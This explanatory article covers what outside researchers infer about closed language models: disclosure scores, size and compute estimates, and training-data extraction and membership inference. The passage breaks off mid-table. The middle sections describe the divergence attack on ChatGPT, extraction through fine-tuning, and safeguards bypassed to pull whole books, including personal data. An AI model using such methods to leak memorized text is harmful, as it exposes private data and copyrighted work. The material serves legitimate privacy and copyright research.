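# What outside researchers have discovered about closed AI models by technical means

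## What closed models conceal and what outsiders can observe

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the program is good at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of writing. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and inspect the model. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets outsiders use the model only through a product, such as a chat application, or through an API, the paid interface through which programs send text to a model and receive its output. Outsiders then have black-box access, which means they choose the inputs and see the outputs but cannot see the weights, the code or the training data.

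Release through an API was the most common form of release among the important models that Stanford's annual AI Index tracked in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Outside researchers have nonetheless worked out a fair amount about closed models, partly by querying them and analysing the responses, and partly by reasoning from prices, hardware and leaks.

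### What developers withhold

Developers of closed models usually withhold the parameter count, architecture, training data, training compute and system prompt. The parameter count is the number of weights, the standard measure of a model's size, and the architecture is the arrangement of those weights into working parts. The training data matter to writers whose work may be included and to anyone interpreting a test score, since the data may include the test questions. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, is a common measure of a project's scale. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's conversation, usually out of the user's sight.

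Secrecy about the first four increased in March 2023. OpenAI had published a long research paper with GPT-3 in 2020, but its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says only that GPT-4 is a Transformer (the standard design for language models) trained on public and licensed data to predict text, then adjusted with human feedback. The report gives no further details about model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason, and that safety would become a reason to withhold such details as models grew more capable of harm.

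OpenAI withheld some details of GPT-4 but disclosed others. It published a chart to show that it had predicted the model's final error rate from much smaller models, none of which had used more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. The chart's horizontal axis is scaled so that GPT-4's compute equals 1, so readers can see the shape of the curve but not how much compute GPT-4 used. In footnotes on testing, OpenAI disclosed that the training mix included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and that it had accidentally included portions of a benchmark called BIG-bench. OpenAI also promised to give further technical details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

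Documentation has since become more scattered. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the series, finds that OpenAI has documented its later models through system cards (safety reports that accompany a release), launch posts and product pages. According to Stanford HAI (2026), the institute that compiles the AI Index, parameter counts, dataset sizes and training durations are no longer public for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These gaps distort the public record. In a summary of the Index, the United Nations University (UNU) notes that reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years while independent estimates of training compute kept rising. Models may have stopped growing, but the same pattern would appear if the developers of the largest ones had stopped reporting parameter counts.

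### How disclosure stands now

The most systematic measure of what AI companies make public is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on their flagship models as of May 2025. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Exame was still reporting this third edition in October 2026, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

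That fall overstates the change in the companies' behaviour, though it is hard to calculate by how much. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept 9 unchanged and deliberately made several harder to satisfy. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 per cent the year before. Still, companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed a training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

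The scores under particular headings say more about closed models than the average does. Eight of the 13 companies had closed flagship models. Leaving out Midjourney, which makes images, they satisfied the following percentages of the indicators under five headings:

| Developer and model | Data acquisition | Data properties | Compute | Model information | Model behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
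| Amazon, Nova Premier | 17 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 75 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 75 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 58 | 40 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 75 |
| Average of all 13 companies | 31 | 15 | 26 | 38 | 67 |

"Model information" covers size and architecture, and "data properties" covers the amount and composition of the training data. Amazon, Google and xAI each scored 11 per cent for compute, or one indicator out of nine, for saying that they train on their own machines. Writer, a smaller company that sells to businesses, disclosed its compute in full without publishing its weights, so a developer can keep a model closed and still disclose how it was made. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright litigation discourages openness about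 data and that companies see their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage.

System prompts are the partial exception. One of the four indicators under "model behaviour policy" is whether the company discloses the default system prompt for at least one channel through which it distributes the model. Anthropic satisfied all four. A score of 75 does not show which indicator a company missed, and publishing the prompt for one product does not reveal the prompts for others.

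The European Union's AI Act may make more known about training data, because it requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used. This requirement took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. A summary is unlikely to show whether a particular book or web page was included.

### From text to probabilities

Much of what outsiders have learned depends on the last few steps of a language model's calculation. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, is a convenient example because its dimensions are public.

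The program first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The program then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In Llama 2 7B each vector has 4,096 entries, and this length is called the model's hidden dimension, or width. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. In each layer, attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. After the final layer, the last token's vector, *h*, contains what the model has computed about how the text should continue.

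To turn *h* into a prediction, the model multiplies it by a matrix *W* that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W h

The result is a list of 32,000 logits, one raw score for each possible next token. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

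Besides the chosen token, some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the pᵢ, usually for only a few of the most likely tokens. Some also offer a logit bias, which lets users add a number to the logit of any token they choose before the softmax. If a user adds 2 to the third logit in the toy case, the probabilities become roughly 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The third token becomes much more likely, but the ratio between the first two stays the same, so a user can raise an unlikely token into the few that the API reports and then calculate what its probability would have been without the bias.

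All 32,000 logits are computed from the same 4,096 numbers in *h*, so they cannot all vary independently. Someone who collects enough complete sets of logits can in principle find the model's width by counting the independent directions in which the logits vary.

### Parameters, experts and training compute

Most of a model's parameters are entries of the matrices inside its layers, and the rest are entries of *W* and the table of token vectors. In a conventional model, each layer has about 12*d*² parameters, where *d* is the width. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so its layers hold about 12 × 32 × 4,096², or 6.4 billion, parameters. The token table and *W* bring the total to roughly 6.7 billion. Width therefore constrains a model's size but does not determine it, because size also depends on the number of layers.

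Many recent models use a mixture of experts, which weakens the link further. In this design, a layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token through only a few of them. Developers therefore quote both total and active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters in total, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters, while the amount of information the model can store should depend more on the total. An estimate of a closed model's size that does not specify whether it counts total or active parameters can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

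Training compute follows from size by a simple rule. When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training then requires a backward pass, in which the program works out how to change each parameter, and this costs about twice as much again. With *N* active parameters and *D* training tokens, the total is about

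C ≈ 6 N D

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total of 671 billion parameters by mistake would give about 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times too much. The rule leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention, which grows with the length of the text, and it covers only a single training run, not the experiments and failed attempts before it.

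Any two of parameter count, training tokens and training compute yield the third. For open models, this often makes up for incomplete documentation. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited 41 open-weight releases and found that 37 met the criterion for stating the size of the training data, while only 2 met the one for the compute of the final run. An outsider can count the parameters in the published weights, take the token count from the developer's report and calculate the compute. For most closed models, all three quantities are missing, so outsiders must estimate at least two before they can calculate the third.

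### What reaches the outside

A company that sells access to a model cannot hide everything about it. Six kinds of trace are open to an outsider.

| What outsiders can see | What shapes it | What it can be evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Returned text | Weights, training data, system prompt | Training text stored in the weights; hidden instructions; the amount of knowledge, and so the size |
| Log-probabilities | The final vector and the matrix *W* | Width; whether a given text was in the training data |
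| Response time | Active parameters, hardware, number of users | Approximate size; a change of model behind an unchanged name |
| Price per token | Serving cost, profit margin, competition | Approximate size |
| Files shipped with products | What engineers packed into the software | System prompts; internal model names |
| Public records of hardware | Construction, power supply, chip purchases | Training compute |

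The text a model returns is the easiest evidence to collect, but also the easiest to misread. A model that reproduces several paragraphs of a newspaper article word for word was almost certainly trained on them. But a model's statement of its own parameter count is very weak evidence, because the model cannot count its weights and may be repeating a guess from a web page or making up a number.

Outsiders can draw the most exact conclusions from log-probabilities, because these are calculated directly from the model's internal values, but providers have restricted outside access to them. Response time and price are less direct evidence. A slow answer may come from a large model or a busy server, and a company may sell below cost to win customers, so inferences from either depend on assumptions about hardware and business that outsiders can rarely check.

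Outsiders can learn about a company's hardware without examining its models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, uses satellite images and permits to track the computing capacity, power use and construction of large data centres. These records can show how much computing power a company had, but not how much of it went into a particular model.

### Grades of support

Claims about closed models differ widely in how well anyone has checked them, and it helps to sort them into three grades.

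A claim is *confirmed by the developer* if the company has published the fact, acknowledged it in public or told the researchers their result was correct. This is the strongest grade, but it applies only to the model version in question. A company may also confirm that a number is right without letting anyone publish it.

A claim is *checked against models of known properties* if the researchers first tested their method on models for which they knew the answer, usually open ones, and measured its error. These errors can be used to calculate a prediction interval, the range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. An interval derived from open models of modest size is reliable for a much larger closed model only if the measurement relates to the property in the same way at that scale and in that design, and nobody outside the company can verify that it does.

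Everything else is *unconfirmed*: leaks, anonymous remarks, and calculations from assumptions that no one has tested on a known case. This includes the widely repeated leaked figures for GPT-4's size and architecture. An unconfirmed claim may well be true, and it becomes more credible if independent evidence supports the same answer. But the evidence is often not independent, since an analyst who has seen a leaked number can choose assumptions that reproduce it.

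## Recovering training text word for word

The most direct evidence about a closed model's training data is training text that the model outputs. Language models store part of their training text in a form that they can reproduce exactly. Researchers call this memorization, and they call it extraction when someone gets a model to output the stored text. Cooper (2026) points out in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that a model's weights may hold text that nobody manages to extract.

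### Why a long exact match is strong evidence

A model writes one token at a time, so its probability of writing a given passage is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

When a model's output exactly matches a long passage, memorization is a far better explanation than coincidence, unless the text is predictable, like a sequence of numbers. Suppose a model was not trained on a passage but still gives each correct next token a probability of one half, which is generous for ordinary prose. It will produce a given run of 5 tokens about once in 32 attempts, but a run of 50 tokens only about once in 10¹⁵. If the training data contained many copies of the passage, each probability may be close to 1, and the model may write all 50 tokens on the first attempt.

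Real probabilities vary from text to text, so a threshold must be based on measurements. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) measured how often long overlaps occur by chance. The group, mostly from Google DeepMind and several universities, searched a large public training set for passages that matched news articles written after the set was compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens. They doubled this length to be safe and counted text as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row, or about 38 words, matched exactly. They also discarded repetitive strings such as lists of numbers.

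Outsiders also lack a closed model's training data to compare with its output. Researchers who extracted about 600 passages from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2021 checked each one by searching Google by hand. Nasr and colleagues automated the search. They merged four public collections of web text, books, code and papers into a 9-terabyte corpus and built a suffix array, which is a sorted index of every position in the text. A program can find a phrase in this index much as a person finds a word in a dictionary, by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie. The index took up 45 terabytes, so they split it into 32 parts. The whole computation for the study took three weeks on one large machine.

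A match with this corpus shows that the passage existed independently of the model, and the length of the match makes it very likely that some copy was in the training data. It does not show that the developer trained on any of the four collections. The method misses any passage that isn't in the corpus, so the counts are lower bounds.

The researchers first ran their procedure on nine open models whose training sets are public, so they could look up each output in the data. Between 0.16 and 1.44 per cent of the tokens these models generated belonged to memorized passages of 50 tokens or more. The researchers had therefore checked the method against known training data before applying it to closed models, although no developer has confirmed the individual passages recovered from those models.

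### Extracting text from ChatGPT

The usual way to extract training text from an open model is to give it a few words from a web page and let it continue. Nasr and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and collected 50 million tokens of output. By this test alone, ChatGPT appeared to have memorized almost nothing. Only 0.02 per cent of the tokens belonged to memorized passages, compared with 0.031 per cent for a much smaller open model with 1.3 billion parameters.

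GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related OpenAI model that follows instructions but does not hold conversations, produced memorized text at about 40 times the chat model's rate, or 0.85 per cent of its output. If the two models had similar training on web text, the chat model had probably memorized a great deal too, and something was keeping it from reproducing that text.

Two features of chat models could have this effect. The product puts each request in a conversational format, so the model starts a new reply instead of continuing the user's sentence. Developers also give chat models further training, often called alignment, that rewards helpful answers and discourages unwanted ones, including those that recite training data. The memorized text may remain in the model's weights despite both steps.

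The researchers got around both with what they called a divergence attack. They gave the model a long, repetitive task. After several hundred repetitions it stopped and began generating unrelated text, more like a model that had been trained only to continue web pages. Most of this text was nonsense, but a small part exactly matched material in the 9-terabyte corpus.

It is uncertain why repetition has this effect. In training, developers join many documents with a special marker between them, and a model learns to disregard what came before the marker. The researchers suspected that long repetition acts like this marker. They could not look inside ChatGPT, so they examined LLaMA 7B, an open model, and found that its internal vectors for the repeated tokens came to resemble those for the marker. This only partly supports their explanation, because LLaMA stopped repeating, as ChatGPT had,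 but did not go on to produce training text.

With about $200 of queries, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 unique memorized passages from ChatGPT. Roughly 3 per cent of the output was memorized text, about 150 times the rate they had obtained with ordinary prompts. Several hundred passages were longer than 1,000 characters, and the longest, a website's terms of service, exceeded 4,000. The passages included whole poems, paragraphs from novels, the abstract of a paper in *Nature*, fragments of program code and a bitcoin address, which is a string of random characters that a model has essentially no chance of guessing.

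Some of the passages contained personal data. The researchers examined 15,000 outputs for names, birthdays, telephone numbers, addresses and similar details, then looked up each candidate in the corpus to exclude details the model had made up. They found memorized personal information in 16.9 per cent of the outputs. Because the attack produced these outputs, the figure does not show how much of the training data is personal.

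A reporter confirmed part of the result without the corpus for 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, by searching for passages the researchers had published and finding them on live web pages, including news stories, blogs and comment threads. By then OpenAI had blocked the request the attack relied on.

### How much more there may be

Nasr and colleagues searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them on the web, compared with 70 in their corpus. They counted nearly exact copies as matches in the Google search, which explains some of the difference, but the corpus clearly missed a good deal of memorized text.

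Estimating how much text ChatGPT could reproduce in total is harder. The researchers began with a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised for predicting how often a sample will turn up something new. In its simplest form,

P(next item is new) ≈ N₁ / N

where N is the number of items drawn so far and N₁ is the number of them seen exactly once. If almost every draw is a repeat, the supply is nearly exhausted. In the ChatGPT sample, over 93 per cent of the distinct memorized passages had appeared only once, so further queries would have gone on producing new ones. Applying the method repeatedly, the researchers arrived at a minimum of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences.

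They had little confidence in that figure. On GPT-Neo 6B, an open model that they had sampled much more heavily, the estimate stabilized only after about 500 million extracted examples, and they had well under a thousandth of that number for ChatGPT. They therefore also estimated that if ChatGPT's yield fell off with further queries as slowly as GPT-Neo's had, its memorized text would total hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte. They observed the 10,000 passages, but the gigabyte estimate assumes that the two models are similar, even though ChatGPT's size is unknown, and nobody has tested it with a larger budget.

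### Extraction by fine-tuning

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR. It raised the count for the original $200 of queries to 27,171 unique examples. The researchers also searched automatically for telephone numbers and email addresses, and found at least one in 9.5 per cent of the outputs that departed from the repetitive task. This figure leaves out names and postal addresses, so it does not contradict the earlier 16.9 per cent.

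The divergence attack did not work on GPT-4. On Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, it yielded text from only 23 training documents at a cost of $113, although the model stopped doing the repetitive task in 44 per cent of cases. A model can thus depart from its chat behaviour without reproducing memorized text. The researchers wanted a method that depended less on one model's quirks.

They found one in fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train a developer's model further on their own examples, usually to adapt it to their business. The researchers used it to undo the chat behaviour, so that the model would again continue whatever text it received. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 passages, either from a public collection or from the text they had already extracted from ChatGPT. They then prompted it with unrelated snippets of Wikipedia and counted the memorized passages in its output, leaving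 out any that were in the fine-tuning examples.

The table gives the percentage of output tokens that belonged to memorized passages. It includes the chat version of Llama 2 as a comparison.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on public documents | Fine-tuned on text extracted from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.08 | 4.27 | 16.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.60 | 4.80 | 11.35 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70 billion parameters | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1.44 |

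The fine-tuning cost about $3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $30 for GPT-4, to which OpenAI had given the researchers special access. A thousand short examples could hardly have taught either model the many unrelated passages it later produced, so the text must already have been in the weights.

Meta also published the version of Llama 2 that preceded chat training, and 4.11 per cent of its output was memorized text. Fine-tuning the chat version raised its share to at most 1.44 per cent. If OpenAI's models behave similarly, even the high rates in the table understate how much training text those models could reproduce before chat training.

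Fine-tuning also let researchers test whether a model would reproduce a particular document, whereas with the divergence attack they could not choose what text it produced. They gave the fine-tuned model the opening of a document and checked whether the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. They did so more than 75 per cent of the time for passages that ChatGPT was known to have memorized, and about 4 per cent of the time for excerpts from published books. The researchers did not know how many of those books were in the training data, so they could not convert the 4 per cent into a rate of memorization. A fine-tuned GPT-4 also reproduced parts of several New York Times articles.

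### Extracting whole books

The works that concern authors and publishers are much longer than 50 tokens. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether they could recover long stretches of particular books from four commercial models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They ran the experiments in August and September 2025.

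The researchers chose thirteen books, eleven under US copyright and two in the public domain. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, was already known to have memorized most of them heavily. The results therefore show what can happen with famous and widely copied works, and a typical book would probably yield much less text.

The researchers first gave a model part of a short passage from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply reproduced at least 60 per cent of the rest of the passage in one unbroken run of words, they repeatedly asked for more until the model refused, it reached an ending or the query budget ran out. They supplied no further text from the book, so anything beyond the opening had to come from the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with direct requests, but the researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 first.

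A long output seldom matches a book perfectly, since one changed word breaks an exact match. The researchers therefore devised a measure that tolerates small differences but ignores short resemblances. A program first finds runs of identical words that occur in the same order in the book and the output. It joins neighbouring runs if no more than 2 words separate them, and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins what remains across gaps of up to 10 words and discards everything shorter than 100 words. If *m* is the number of matching words that survive and |B| is the length of the book in words, the score is

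near-verbatim recall = m / |B|

The program does not count the words in the gaps. In one passage of *Frankenstein*, it joined six fragments into a block of 141 matching words, which passed the final test. In an output based on *The Da Vinci Code*, it found several shorter matches but counted none of them.

The scores for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were 95.8 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 for Grok 3 and 4.0 for GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94 per cent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, and at least 32 per cent of three other books. Most other combinations of model and book scored 10 per cent or less. Because the score is relative to the book's length, a low percentage can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced about 3,700 words of *A Game of Thrones*, for a score of 1.3 per cent.

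For four of the books, the researchers reported the longest near-verbatim passage, in words, and the cost of the second phase:

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 6,658 ($119.97) | 821 ($1.37) | 9,070 ($2.44) | 6,337 ($8.16) |
| *Frankenstein* | 8,732 ($55.41) | 474 ($0.19) | 448 ($0.38) | 275 ($77.12) |
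| *The Hobbit* | 8,835 ($134.87) | 205 ($0.16) | 571 ($0.52) | 1,816 ($23.40) |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 1,091 ($124.49) | 0 ($0.16) | 138 ($0.36) | 836 ($42.36) |

These figures do not rank the models by how much they have memorized, because the researchers used different settings for each model, chosen for good results in early trials, and mostly reported the best single run. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the *Harry Potter* score varied considerably with two settings that discourage repetition. GPT-4.1's costs were low partly because its refusals ended these four runs after 4 to 33 requests, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs lasted for hundreds.

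GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones* because the scenes it produced had the novel's characters and events but different wording. The model evidently had information about the story, but this could have come from summaries and reviews, so the scenes are no evidence that the novel itself was in the training data.

As a control, Ahmed and colleagues also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had been trained. None of the models got past the first phase. One novel is a small control, but the result makes it less likely that the models were reconstructing the other books from their openings by skill alone. Skill is also a poor explanation for thousands of consecutive words that match a particular edition.

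### A dispute over short matches

In September 2026, Cooper published a critique of another study of book extraction, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, after people considering copyright lawsuits had asked about using it as evidence. The study fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, and claimed that a fine-tuned model could reproduce up to 85 or 90 per cent of a book. Cooper disputes those percentages, but accepts that fine-tuning can expose memorized text and that some of the study's longest passages, up to about 460 words, are genuine extraction.

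The study's researchers divided each book into excerpts of a few hundred words and had GPT-4o write a detailed plot summary of each. They gave the summary to a fine-tuned model, asked for a passage in the author's style, and repeated this 100 times per excerpt. A word in the book counted as covered if any of the outputs contained it in a matching run of five or more words, and the final score pooled all the matches.

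A five-word match is too short to rule out coincidence, and pooling outputs makes a coincidental match more likely. If a model has a 1 in 32 chance of producing a particular short phrase in one attempt, as in the earlier illustration, it has about a 96 per cent chance of producing it at least once in 100 independent attempts. Cooper found a sign of this in the published results. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the study reported coverage of between 20 and 51 per cent, yet no single output matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

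The summaries create a second problem because they give the model names, events and distinctive words in the order they appear in the book. The researchers removed runs of five words that a matching passage shared with the prompt. But a model could still rearrange words from the summary into a phrase that occurs in the book, and that phrase would count as memorized.

Testing the models on books published after their training would have measured how often such false matches occur, but the study did not do this. It did test models fine-tuned on invented stories instead of real novels. In that condition, GPT-4o still scored 19.4 per cent on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which the study described as close to no extraction. Cooper objects that the same percentage cannot be negligible in a control and evidence of memorization in the main experiment. The score is also not a clean measure of false matches,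 because *The Handmaid's Tale* may well have been in GPT-4o's original training data. The true figures are probably lower than the headline claims, but the published results do not show how much lower.

Cost matters to the dispute because copyright law also considers whether a copy could replace the original in the market. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs alone cost at least $11,500. This produced only scattered fragments, and assembling them would have required a copy of the book. Ahmed and colleagues started with no more than a book's opening and recovered most of the book in order, in one case for less than three dollars. Cooper co-authored that study and both papers on ChatGPT, so has a stake in the stricter standard, but readers can check the objections against the criticised study's method and results.

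### What extracted text leaves unknown

If a model reproduces a long passage that neither the prompt nor a search tool supplied, that passage was in the training data, though the rest of the work may not have been. The first chapter of a popular novel, for example, may appear on many websites that do not carry the whole book. Ahmed and colleagues therefore claimed that complete books were in the training data only for the four that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost in full. Even then, researchers cannot tell from the text alone whether the developer got the book from a purchased copy, a pirate library or a general collection of web pages.

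Extracted passages are also a poor sample of the training set. Models memorize text more readily when the training data contain many copies of it, so licences, standard legal notices and famous books are overrepresented. The extraction method adds another bias. In the ChatGPT experiments, asking the model to repeat certain words produced more than 100 times as much memorized text as asking it to repeat others, and literary words tended to produce literature.

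The comparison corpus further limits the sample, because researchers can recognise only text they already have. They might miss material in an output that OpenAI licensed privately. Nasr and colleagues compared ChatGPT's output with four public collections and found the least overlap with RefinedWeb, although it was more than twice the size of the Pile, another of the four. They suggested that the training data was more like the Pile or the larger collection Dolma. This is a reasonable clue to the kinds of sources OpenAI used, but it cannot show the proportions of books, code and web pages in the training set.

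Researchers who fail to extract a text learn almost nothing about whether it was in the training data. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT with the divergence attack, gave the same chat model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked it to finish. It completed only 3.5 per cent correctly. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the related model without chat training, completed 75 per cent. Anyone who had tested only the chat model with ordinary requests would have wrongly concluded that it had memorized very little.

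Extraction is incomplete even for open models without chat training. Several hundred billion tokens of output from GPT-Neo 6B contained only about 35 per cent of a set of passages that the model could complete when given their true beginnings. Refusals add to the uncertainty for commercial models. GPT-4.1 usually stopped at the end of a book's first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues extracted more memorized text by starting again at later chapters. The model also sometimes complied with a request it had refused earlier.

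No model in that study could continue the novel from July 2025, which was too recent to have been in the training data. All the models also failed to continue *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in Books3, a collection of pirated books that had circulated among AI developers for years. The novel may have been absent from all four training sets, present but not memorized, or memorized but not extracted. Researchers have tried to distinguish such cases with statistical tests that do not require verbatim output.

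## Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. It works if the model responds slightly differently to texts it was trained on than to texts it has never processed, a difference that can show up over many questions. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that outsiders could do this with black-box access. They used commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon to train models that sort records into categories, then tested the method on those models. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, so learning that someone's record was in it would reveal that the person had stayed in a hospital.

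### How the test works

Researchers first choose a score that should differ between texts the model was trained on and texts it was not. The simplest is the loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token of the text:

L(x) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Training lowers a model's loss on the training texts, so texts with a low loss are more likely, on average, to have been among them, as Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. Most closed models do not give outsiders the probabilities needed to calculate this loss for a text they supply, so researchers often quiz the model about the text and use its success rate instead.

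A single score means little, because some texts are easy to predict or recognise even for a model that was never trained on them. Researchers therefore score both suspects, which are texts that may have been in the training data, and controls, which are texts that cannot have been. Controls are usually texts that appeared after the model's cutoff, the latest date its training data covers. If training did not affect the suspects' scores and the groups are otherwise alike, both groups' scores should have the same distribution.

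The usual measure of the difference is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen suspect scores higher than a randomly chosen control, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(suspect > control) + ½ P(suspect = control)

An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores do not separate the groups at all, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. Suppose five suspect books score 9, 8, 7, 5 and 2 on a quiz, and five controls score 6, 4, 3, 1 and 0. There are 25 ways to pair a suspect with a control, and the suspect scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84.

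To decide about a particular book, the researchers also need a threshold. If they flag every book that scores 5 or more, they flag four of the five suspects and one of the five controls, so the false-positive rate (the share of unused books flagged) is about 20 per cent. That would be high in practice. If a developer had used 100 of 1,000 candidate books, a test that flagged 80 per cent of the used books and 20 per cent of the others would flag 80 books correctly and 180 wrongly.

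Raising the threshold to 7 removes the false positive from the example, but five controls are too few to show that the false-positive rate is low. A test with a false-positive rate of 45 per cent would flag none of five controls about once in twenty tries.

### Missing names in novels

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested which novels GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had memorized. OpenAI's API did not return word probabilities at the time, so they blanked out a character's name in each test passage and asked the model to supply it. They drew 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020. Each passage was 40 to 60 tokens long and contained no names except the one they blanked out.

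The passages give almost no clue to the answer. One of the researchers tried the quiz without looking anything up and got nothing right. Always guessing "Mary", the most common name, would have been correct 0.6 per cent of the time. GPT-4 gave the right name for 98 per cent of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76 per cent of those from the first *Harry Potter* novel and 57 per cent of those from *1984*. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 82, 43 and 30 per cent on the same books.

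The scores varied greatly by kind of book. GPT-4 averaged about 24 per cent on classics published before 1923 and on science fiction and fantasy, but only 3.3 per cent on bestsellers and 1.7 per cent on novels by Black authors. Scores also tended to be higher for books whose sentences turned up more often in web searches. The rank correlation between a book's score and the number of Google results was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later books.

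This is good evidence that GPT-4 had learned details of these texts, but weaker evidence that OpenAI trained it on copies of the books, since well-known passages also appear on other websites. Chang and colleagues were able to check their method on BERT, an older Google model whose training data are public. BERT scored close to zero on almost every book but correctly identified 13 per cent of the names in *Fifty Shades of Grey*. The researchers then found the novel in BookCorpus, one of BERT's training collections.

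### Paywalled books and GPT-4o

In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) looked for text that OpenAI could not have collected from ordinary public web pages. O'Reilly Media, which publishes technical books, provided them with 34 of its titles. The publisher offers part of each book as a free preview, including the first 1,500 characters of every chapter, and sells access to the rest. OpenAI had no licence for the books.

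The researchers used a multiple-choice quiz called DE-COP. They divided the books into 13,962 paragraphs of about 120 words and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase each one three times. They showed an OpenAI model the four versions and asked which was the original. Because models tend to favour certain answer positions, the researchers repeated each question in all 24 possible orders. A book's score was the average share of correct answers, and random guessing would give 25 per cent.

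The table gives the share of correct answers on books published after each model's cutoff, followed by the AUROC for separating earlier books from later ones, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | Cutoff | Correct answers on later books | AUROC, paywalled text | AUROC, free previews |
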